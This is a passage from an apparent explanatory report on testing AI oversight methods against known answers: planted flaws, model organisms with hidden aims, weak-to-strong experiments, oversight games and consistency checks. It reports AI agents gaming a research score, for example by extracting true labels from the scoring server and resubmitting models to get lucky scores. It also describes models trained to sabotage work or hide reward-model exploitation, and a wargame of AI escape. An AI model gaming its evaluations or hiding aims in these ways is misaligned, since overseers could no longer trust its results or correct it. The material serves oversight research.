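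A more direct check is to make harmless edits as well, such as rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. If judges flag the harmless edits as often as the flaws, they are reacting to the editing. Evaluators can also require judges to say what the flaw is. Ebadian and colleagues examined cases where a model had chosen the original in only one of the two orders, which might have been luck. For the more capable models, their explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw more than 86% of the time, according to an AI judge.

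To make planted errors more natural, McAleese and colleagues suggest training a model to insert mistakes like those it already makes. Another option is to use real errors. Ebadian and colleagues mention SPOT, a benchmark of errors in published papers that were later corrected or retracted by their authors or journals. These errors show no traces of planting, but somebody had to catch them, so they too may be easier to find than the errors nobody has caught.

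Judges who expect a flaw may also search harder than usual. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on 896 difficult pairs of experiments when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one experiment in each pair contained a flaw. An overseer in a test can usually guess that there is a flaw to find, but one who reviews thousands of harmless actions a week has little reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

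### Planting failures in ordinary work

An evaluator can deliberately add a stand-in for a real failure to the kind of work the overseer will review, then count how often the overseer misses it.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, across all of their own AI agents' activity and report the share that neither AI monitors nor human reviewers catch. This tests the monitors and reviewers together. Suppose the monitors flag 60% of the planted flaws and the reviewers recognise 90% of those as real problems. Measured alone, the reviewers look excellent, but 46% of the planted flaws get through, most of them without a person ever seeing them.

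*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests a similar test, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate evaluation results, and records how often its oversight catches these attempts. The paper acknowledges that such controlled experiments do not quite measure the oversight a company achieves in practice. A sandbox may not reproduce the time pressure and volume of real work, and a model told to sabotage work may do it differently from one that has its own reasons.

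### Overseers with known flaws

Researchers can also plant the flaw in the overseer to show which kinds of weakness an oversight method makes up for. One experiment used a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model gives a one-word clue, and a program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it guesses a "bad" word. The model's true score is the number of "good" words the program guesses before that.

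Each overseer was a short, deliberately flawed program that tried to judge the clue. The researchers compared two kinds of help. In the first, the clue-giver had to list its target words, so the overseer no longer had to search for them. In the second, another model also offered critiques, each claiming that the program would guess a particular bad word before one of the targets.

| Overseer's flaw | Does listing the targets make up for it? | Do critiques make up for it? |
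|---|---|---|
| Ignores some good words | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores some bad words | No | Yes |
| Underestimates how similar some bad words are to the clue | No | No |

These results follow from how the researchers wrote the programs, so they are not evidence about people. They illustrate why the same help can work for one overseer and fail for another. A critique can draw attention to something the overseer would have skipped, but it does not help if the overseer then misjudges it. So we may learn little from a test on lazy overseers about how the method would work with biased ones.

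### Models with a hidden aim

An overseer sometimes has to judge a whole model rather than one piece of work. To test this kind of judgment against a known answer, researchers train a hidden aim or trait into a model and ask auditors to find it. They call such models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

The best-known example comes from a 2025 auditing game at Anthropic, in which a model had the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated this model with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and finally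 to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original game found the hidden aim. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. A human team also cannot play again once it knows the answer, whereas an AI auditor can, because researchers can start each run without any memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI auditor won the game 42% of the time when it pooled the findings of many runs.

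*AuditBench* provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model secretly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, for example, and another praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

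| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from the auditing program Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a technique that alters the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Two of these tools made the agent perform worse. Under the honesty technique, models often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. Researchers who checked only whether a tool's output contained useful evidence could have missed this, because such output can still fail to help the auditor.

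The scoring is generous. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours and always guessed the same ten would succeed with 40 of the 56 models, or 71%, without examining any of them. The real agent did not have the list, but a success rate based on ten guesses still gives little information about false alarms. A guess scored as wrong can also describe a real fault, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults that the original model already had.

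To measure false alarms, an evaluator has to include models without a planted trait. Anthropic did this in a 2026 blind audit of five models, two of them benign. The other three sabotaged work, for example by deleting data, but generally only when Anthropic used them internally. A human auditor working with an AI agent had to predict which models were saboteurs. Five models are too few to measure error rates precisely, and someone who knew there were three saboteurs would have a one in ten chance of naming them all by guessing. Anthropic also did not train the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the test covers only basic cases.

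### Traces left by training

Training a trait into a model can leave clues, just as editing a text can. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 models with planted traits to those of the original models while both read ordinary web text unrelated to the traits. The differences were often enough to reveal the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI auditor given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as auditors that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

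A trait that emerges during a developer's normal training might not leave as clear a signal, because the training covers so many subjects. Auditors would then do worse on real hidden aims than on planted ones. In the study, mixing unrelated text into the training data as a remedy removed most of the signal but sometimes kept the model from fully learning the trait.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) trained traits into 61 small models in seven ways to see how much the training method matters. They found large differences in how easily interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could find the traits. Much of this variation remained after they accounted for how strongly each model showed its trait. Mixing the trait into a more realistic training process often made it harder to find.

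Poor planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested 19 of these models with a tool that estimates, partway through a model's processing, which words it is likely to produce. The tool tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Training had damaged some of the others so badly that they repeated themselves in ordinary conversation, and an evaluator who tested only damaged models might have discarded a useful tool.

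Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model with a planted trait still knows and converses as much like the original as possible, and that another AI cannot easily tell their reasoning apart. They also propose blending the two models. If W₀ stands for the original model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and W₁ for the weights after planting the trait, the blended model has weights

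(1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where *q* is between 0 and 1. A lower *q* makes the model more natural but weakens the trait, so the evaluator has to stop while there is still something for an auditor to find.

Even when a model with a planted behaviour seems natural, somebody chose that behaviour and trained it in. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviours also help with naturally occurring ones. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these models future ones will resemble. In *AuditBench*, the training method changed the results considerably. The helper that writes varied passages raised the agent's success rate to over 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations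 and were then trained to conceal the behaviour by the stricter of two methods, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

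## Evidence from weaker supervisors and easier tasks

An evaluator who plants an error has an advantage over the overseer because the evaluator knows where it is. An evaluator can get a similar advantage from an ordinary task by hiding the known answers and choosing a supervisor too weak for the task. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small AI model stands in for people, and a larger model stands in for a future system whose work people cannot judge.

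Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this design at OpenAI. It has three steps:

1. The researchers train the small model on true labels, then have it label new examples. Some of these weak labels are wrong.
2. They train the large model on the weak labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on true labels, to find out how well it can do with perfect supervision.

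They then test all three models on examples whose true labels they have kept hidden. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the small model and the fully supervised large model that training on weak labels closes:

PGR = (accuracy after weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy after true labels − weak model's accuracy).

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model is right 75% of the time after training on weak labels and 80% after training on true ones. Training on weak labels then recovers (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 75% of the gap, a PGR of 0.75. If the large model only learned to copy the small model, its PGR would be 0.

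A model with a PGR of 1 has only matched the accuracy of the fully supervised model, which in this example is still wrong a fifth of the time. PGR also exaggerates small differences when the weak supervisor and the fully supervised model are close in accuracy. One point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05 if the gap between them is 20 points, but by 0.25 if the gap is 4 points.

A student model can do better than the teacher whose labels it learned from. Burns and colleagues argue that this is possible because the labels only need to bring out skills the student already has, not teach it new ones. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably already has some idea of whether a program follows the user's instructions.

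### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to 0 with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor and student were similar in size. PGR was usually about 0.1 when the task was to predict which of ChatGPT's replies people would prefer, as preference models do.

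Leike, who worked on the study, cared more about this last task than about the language tasks. He took its low score as some evidence that ordinary human feedback will leave future models performing below their abilities. He cautioned that this is an argument by analogy rather than a proof, because people differ from small models and can still usually tell whether a chatbot's reply is good.

Students partly learned their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during training. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.15, but the researchers needed the true labels to find that moment. Rewarding the student during training for confident predictions, even when these contradicted the weak labels, worked better. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised PGR on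 the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

A more accurate supervisor does not always train a better student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this for students that learn in a simple, linear way. Such a student can represent only some of the patterns in its supervisor's labels, so its performance depends on whether the patterns it drops are errors or correct.

In one of their examples, the student drops one component of the labels. If that component is correct, the student's average squared error is 4.25 and the teacher's is 3.25. If it is wrong, the student's error is 8.25 and the teacher's is 11.25. The teacher's labels and the student's predictions are identical in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can show whether the training helped. True labels can, and a developer may not need many, because choosing how much to trust each of five supervisors depends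 on at most four unknown quantities, however complex the student is.

### Nine copies of Claude work on the problem

In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods, an experiment Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The weak Qwen model had about 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one about 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

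Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace, and they could share findings on a forum and read one another's code. The true labels stayed on a separate server, which returned a PGR for each set of predictions an agent sent, with no limit on submissions.

After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. In the example above, that would mean 79.4% accuracy against a ceiling of 80%. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

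Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers. Prescribing a fixed sequence of research steps also limited their progress.

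The comparison with the researchers is uneven because two people working eight hours a day would have put in about 110 hours, and they tuned existing methods instead of inventing new ones. The agents' score is also not directly comparable with Burns and colleagues' results, because the agents could use methods that rely less on the weak labels. For example, one method with a PGR of 0.93 used a consistency check that requires no labels. It adjusted the student until its preferences were confident and stayed the same when the two replies swapped places.

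### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise PGR without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues had tried to make their tests resistant to this, but none of them predicted the tricks that the agents used:

- In the mathematics test, the student had to judge whether an answer was correct. An agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
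- In the coding test, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also sorted the programs by which AI model had probably written them, because some models made more mistakes than others.
- Agents extracted true labels from the scoring server. If changing one prediction raises the score, the new prediction is right, and if the score falls, the old one was. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.
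- In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point, and used the best-scoring copy to train the next generation.

Even the last trick, which needs no access to labels, can raise PGR substantially. Suppose a method's measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 100 runs typically scores about 2.5 points above the average. If the performance gap is 20 points, that adds about 0.12 to PGR, even though the method is no better.

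Anthropic disqualified entries it caught cheating and used chat preferences for the main search because they were harder to game. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring let the agents tune their methods on the test set, so 0.97 is probably too high. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

### Whether the gains carried over

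Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, allowing themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods. They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems.

| Method | New setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | Mathematics | PGR 0.94 |
| Best method | Coding | PGR 0.47 |
| Runner-up | Mathematics | PGR 0.75 |
| Runner-up | Coding | Made matters worse |
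| Method with a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain of 0.5 points, within the noise |

The runner-up failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. Similarly, Sonnet 4's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of drawing out those preferences would have helped.

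In its summary, Anthropic describes the method it tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective. But according to the technical report, that method had scored 0.78, so the trial does not show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked.

Testing on unfamiliar data is a sensible way to check for gaming, but it missed some of the tricks. On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on new problems that Wen and colleagues had chosen to be different. Choosing the most common answer, for example, often gives the right answer on competition problems too. Finding out whether the student had learned anything from its teacher required looking at how each method worked.

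### Research that has a number to raise

Anthropic chose this problem because a single number measures success, and says most alignment problems are not as neat. For problems with such a number, the experiment suggests that agents can cheaply try far more ideas than people can. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing measures on which agents can raise their scores without cheating.

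The experiment depended on true labels even though the agents were not supposed to see them. Every PGR the server returned contained some information about the labels, and the agents used it to decide what to try next. If people were supervising a system that knew more than they did, nobody could calculate its PGR, because nobody would have the true labels needed for the ceiling. The agents can search for a method on tasks that have labels, but the developer then has to trust that method on tasks without them.

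Chen and colleagues had agents search for ways to reduce ten known failures, and they made the agents' score harder to game. The score was the geometric mean of the agents' improvements on several benchmarks, so failing to improve on even one benchmark gave a score of zero. The agents also had to describe each method in writing before they saw its result.

An AI monitor still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor counted only the cheating it recognised.

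Chen and colleagues also had a model improve a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. This setup is closer to a realistic case than using a half-billion-parameter teacher. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, while Anthropic's training also has to prevent many other failures.

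People chose the measures in both experiments. If agents start designing their own measures, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, a subtle flaw in one would affect all the research that tried to improve scores on it.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

Weak supervisors make mistakes in the labels that the student learns from. A developer could avoid these mistakes by training only on easy tasks, which people can check reliably, and hoping for easy-to-hard generalisation, where the model also learns to do the hard tasks. To test for this, an evaluator uses tasks with known answers, trains a model on the easy ones, and uses the answers to the hard ones only to score it.

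For example, a bank could train an AI overseer on records of 20 actions by the finance agent, each of which an accountant could check in an hour. The bank could then test the overseer on a few full trajectories that accountants had also checked. The overseer might learn to spot missed payments in a record of any length. But if a client lost £400 through 200 small trading fees, the loss would not show up in a record of 20 actions, so the overseer's training would include no examples of this kind of harm.

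The evidence on easy-to-hard generalisation is mixed. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, cite a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues in which training on easy questions worked almost as well on hard ones as training on hard questions did. Their own results are less encouraging. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the past results of thousands of language models, using the formula

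P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. They sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most with neighbouring levels. As the distance grew, the benefit shrank, and some models did worse than they had without any training.

These were fairly small models from 2024, and the results also depend on how difficulty is defined. Kordi and colleagues found that questions hard for people are often not the ones hard for models. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems, but at −0.08 in another. A developer who trains on tasks that people find easy may therefore already include some that are hard for the model. This could make the step to tasks that people cannot check smaller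 than Kordi's results suggest, and might explain why Hase and colleagues, who used several human measures of difficulty, got better results.

Success also depends on what the model sees during training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that models trained only on final answers did much worse as tasks became harder, and that including the reasoning steps in training improved the results. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small problems helped with larger ones of the same form, but it had almost no effect or made the models worse when the same procedure appeared in a different form. Other researchers stress-tested easy-to-hard training in 2026 alongside methods that use no labels, which the next section covers.

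### Four games with known winners

Evaluators can also learn from games between an overseer and a stronger system, because the result shows whether oversight succeeded. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used four such games to estimate how the overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference in strength.

They measured strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one player beats another. If the overseer has a rating of G and its opponent has a rating of H, the overseer's chance of winning is

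1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A player with a 400-point advantage should therefore win about 10 games out of 11. Engels and colleagues gave each model a general rating, based on people's votes on chatbot replies, and separate ratings for how well it played each role in each game. They then fitted lines to estimate how skill in a role rises with general ability. The last column below gives the estimated success rate of oversight when the overseen system's general rating is 400 points above the initial overseer's.

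| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with other players which of them is secretly killing the rest | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice malicious code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-playing game | 9.4% |

Debate looks much more successful than the other games partly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the others.

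The estimates already assume that the overseer has help from intermediate models where this is useful. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would oversee the next, and so on. All the steps have to succeed, so three steps that each have a 90% chance of success give a 73% chance overall. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but a mistake in one could make the next more likely to fail.

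The differences between the games may be more useful than the percentages. In most of the debate tests, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters did not become harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer, mainly because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked rather than hiding them better. A developer would want an oversight method in which, as in Debate, the overseer benefits more than the system when both improve.

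The games are simple, though, and the researchers told the models to deceive. In Wargames, another AI model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the winner treated as known was itself an AI's judgment.

### From known answers to unknown ones

All these designs, along with sandwiching and planted errors, depend on the inference that a method which worked where evaluators knew the answers will also work where they do not.

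The inference is safest when an evaluator can label a random sample of the real cases. If nobody can judge those, the evaluator has to use cases that people can judge, which may differ from the real ones in ways that affect the result.

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurred in very different tasks, which is one reason for optimism. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, student models outperformed their weaker teachers in almost every setting, and larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. It would also help if capability increased in small steps from one system to the next, since researchers can test many pairs of models with gaps of that size.

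The main reason for doubt is that a weak model's errors may differ from a person's. Suppose the people who train the finance agent's overseer wrongly pass every case in which the agent's explanation sounds confident. An overseer that has read vast amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting this mistake. It could then learn to predict its teachers' verdicts instead of judging whether the client was harmed, and would agree with them even when they were wrong. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency. Their student models had not learned to predict what small models would say, so they may have been less likely to copy their teachers than systems that learn from people will be.

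Burns and colleagues also worry that their students had an easier task than future systems will. The students had probably read human discussions of similar questions, so they had already seen good answers. Knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to get out of a future system. In a small test of this, the researchers used an old image classifier to teach newer vision models that had never seen labelled images. The students still did much better than their teacher, which suggests that students don't always need to have seen the answers before.

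Conditions can also change between training and use. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites evidence that confident mistakes in weak labels do much more damage when the student faces unfamiliar data. The tests of the Claude agents' methods are a small check on the inference from one setting to another, because the researchers had labels for the new settings too. Three of the five tests showed clear gains, one showed no measurable gain and one showed worse results. Without those labels, the developer would not have known which result it had got.

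Some people expect that training on enough checkable tasks will make models good at tasks that nobody can check. They can point out that models already write well, even though good writing is hard to define. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so developers could train models on it directly. They see two ways to justify this expectation for harder tasks. Researchers could learn to predict how models generalise, or they could evaluate the hard tasks themselves, which would require an oversight method that already works on them.

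Evaluators can make the tests more realistic. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends, so that the evaluator knows the solution but the model has not read it. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest current models, to check whether the results resemble those from experiments with small models as supervisors. The children would make human mistakes, though probably not the same ones as an accountant reviewing 2,000 transactions.

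## Evidence from agreement, consistency and partial labels

An evaluator can find contradictions in an overseer's judgments without having any correct answers. Suppose an AI overseer reads one of the finance agent's trajectories and gives a 70% probability that the agent harmed the client. In a separate conversation about the same trajectory, it gives a 50% probability that the agent did not harm the client. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong, whatever happened to the client.

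Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) made this into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The evaluator chooses questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, asks the model each question separately, and checks whether its answers are related in that way. If they aren't, at least one is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

### Contradictions in chess, forecasts and bail decisions

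Fluri and colleagues tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. People cannot tell whether Leela's evaluation of a single position is right, although they can see whether it wins a game. They know, however, that rotating the board should not change the evaluation if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. In one position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but 0% after the move it had recommended.

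A stronger version of Leela that searched eight times as many positions still made a sixth to a third as many of these mistakes. An algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many serious ones as random sampling did. A few hundred random checks without a contradiction are therefore weak evidence that an overseer is reliable.

The language models in the study were less consistent. When GPT-4 forecast both an event and its opposite, the sum of the two probabilities was more than 20 points away from 100% in 11% of pairs. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of B times that of A given B must equal the probability of A times that of B given A. In GPT-4's forecasts, these two products differed by more than 4 percentage points in 59% of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them, it refused bail but granted it when the researchers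 made the suspect's criminal record worse.

A consistency check can be wrong when two versions of a question seem to mean the same thing but differ in some detail, since both answers could then be right. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand, but concede that they may have missed some that changed the meaning.

### Why consistency does not prove correctness

An overseer that answers "not harmed" for every client, and "yes" whenever it is asked whether the client escaped harm, never contradicts itself on these questions but has a sensitivity of zero.

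Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested how closely consistency and accuracy go together. They measured an inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, whatever happened. For an event with forecast *p* and its opposite with forecast *q*, this profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is zero when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues used ten such checks on a range of language models, then compared the violations with the models' Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

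| Check | Does always answering 50% pass? | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A and B" fits the probabilities of A and B | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | No | 0.62 | 0.49 |

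A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the checks on conditional probabilities, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. Those checks predicted accuracy most reliably, probably because they are harder to pass without knowledge. But Paleka and colleagues tested only a few forecasters, and they attribute part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy to better models doing better on both.

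Making a forecaster consistent does not necessarily make it accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts until they passed a consistency check, but this did not reliably improve accuracy or performance on other checks. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite, serious inconsistencies between opposites fell from 11% to 3%, but those between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17%. Improving accuracy doesn't fix every inconsistency either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a model to forecast made it more consistent on most of Paleka's checks but less consistent about events and their opposites.

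*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to reconcile the forecasts of a system based on GPT-5.1. A language model with no training for the task removed every measured consistency violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. The paper's own method, a model trained to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise them together, cut violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by less than 3%. The training used the outcomes of past events, so these results do not show that consistency alone can improve forecasts.

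Some questions have no outcome to check, such as how much cleaner rivers are worth. Economists who ask people such questions test whether the answers respond sensibly to the price and to what is on offer. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applied these tests to six language models that advised imaginary households whether to vote for a tax to improve water quality. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the simplest test. In the first round, it recommended a yes vote all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years and the household earned $75,000.

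Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every test that the researchers could score. They recommended the tax less often as it rose, and valued a large region at least as highly as a small area within it. Yet their valuations averaged about four and six times those of people in an earlier survey. The models and the people cannot both be right, but the survey is not ground truth either, so the gap does not prove the models wrong. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could also pass the tests by using a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, reduced for distance.

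### Estimating accuracy from agreement

An evaluator can also compare several judges with one another. Correcting for an imperfect classifier requires knowing its error rates, and under strong assumptions, the evaluator can estimate those rates from the agreement between judges.

Suppose three AI judges read the trajectories of 1,000 clients, half of whom came to harm, and each pair of judges gives the same verdict in 82% of cases. Assume that the judges are equally accurate, that they do equally well on harmed and unharmed clients, and that their errors are independent. Write *a* for their accuracy. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

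a² + (1 − a)² = 0.82.

This simplifies to a² − a + 0.09 = 0, which has two solutions, 0.9 and 0.1. Judges who are wrong 90% of the time agree as often as judges who are right 90% of the time. If the evaluator can assume that the judges are better than chance, their accuracy is 90%.

The judges need not be equally good. If judges 1 and 2 have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and agree at a rate A₁₂, then

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1),

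and the same holds for the other pairs. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include judge 1 and dividing by the third gives

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so judge 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3, so the evaluator can rank the judges without knowing the right verdict on any case.

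Medical statisticians worked this out for doctors and diagnostic tests. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of several clinicians who assess the same patients. In outline, their method works as follows:

1. Start with a rough guess at each patient's true condition, such as the majority opinion.
2. Treat the guesses as true and estimate each clinician's error rates.
3. Use those rates to guess again, giving more weight to the clinicians who seem more reliable.
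4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Hui and Walter (1980) considered two tests, neither of which is a gold standard. Each test is positive or negative, so each person in a group falls into one of four categories. The four shares add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns, namely the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of people who are ill. A second group with a different share of ill people provides three more numbers and adds only one unknown. The six numbers are enough to estimate the six unknowns if each test is equally accurate in both groups and the two tests' errors are independent.

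In Hui and Walter's design, the evaluator needs all six numbers to estimate the error rates, so none is left to check whether the errors are independent.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Suppose the three judges all trust the finance agent's confident explanations, and for this reason all give the wrong verdict in a fifth of cases, as often for harmed clients as for unharmed ones. In the remaining cases they err independently, and each is right with probability *r*. A pair of judges then agrees in all of the first group and some of the second:

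0.2 + 0.8[r² + (1 − r)²] = 0.82.

The expression in brackets must equal 0.775, so r ≈ 0.87. Each judge is right in 0.8 × 0.87, or about 70%, of all cases. The evaluator who assumed independent errors would have estimated 90%.

Looking at all three verdicts together does not help. With two possible verdicts, three judges either all agree or split two against one, and each split contains two disagreeing pairs. Each of the three pairs disagrees in 18% of cases, so splits must make up 3 × 18%/2 = 27% of cases, whatever the reason for the disagreements.

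| | Errors independent | Errors shared in a fifth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Two given judges agree | 82% | 82% |
| All three agree | 73% | 73% |
| The judges split two against one | 27% | 27% |
| Accuracy of each judge | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the majority verdict | 97% | 76% |
| Accuracy when all three agree | 99.9% | 72% |

The evaluator sees only the first three rows. Each combination of verdicts is also equally common in the two columns. In both columns, all three verdicts are "harmed" in 36.5% of cases and "not harmed" in another 36.5%, and each of the six possible splits occurs in 4.5%.

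With more judges, the evaluator could notice that they were unanimous more often than they would be if their errors were independent, but this could also be because some cases are easy. If the judges were all correct in that fifth of cases instead of all wrong, each would have an accuracy of 90% instead of 70%, but every combination of verdicts would be just as common as before, even with a hundred judges.

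True labels for a few unanimous cases would show whether the judges share their mistakes. If they do so as in the table, they are right in only 72% of unanimous cases, and the chance that they would be right in all of 20 randomly chosen ones is about 0.2%. An evaluator with a small budget for labels should therefore use some of it on cases where the judges agree, even though these seem to need checking least.

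AI judges can all be wrong about the same answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, whose true answers the researchers had calculated from 45,441 experimental records. Without seeing the true answers, a leading model accepted 47% of the wrong answers that came from database queries, and two smaller judges accepted 54% and 72%. All three would accept about 18% of these wrong answers if their errors were independent, and 47% if their errors overlapped as much as possible. Giving the leading model relevant passages of text barely improved its agreement with the truth.

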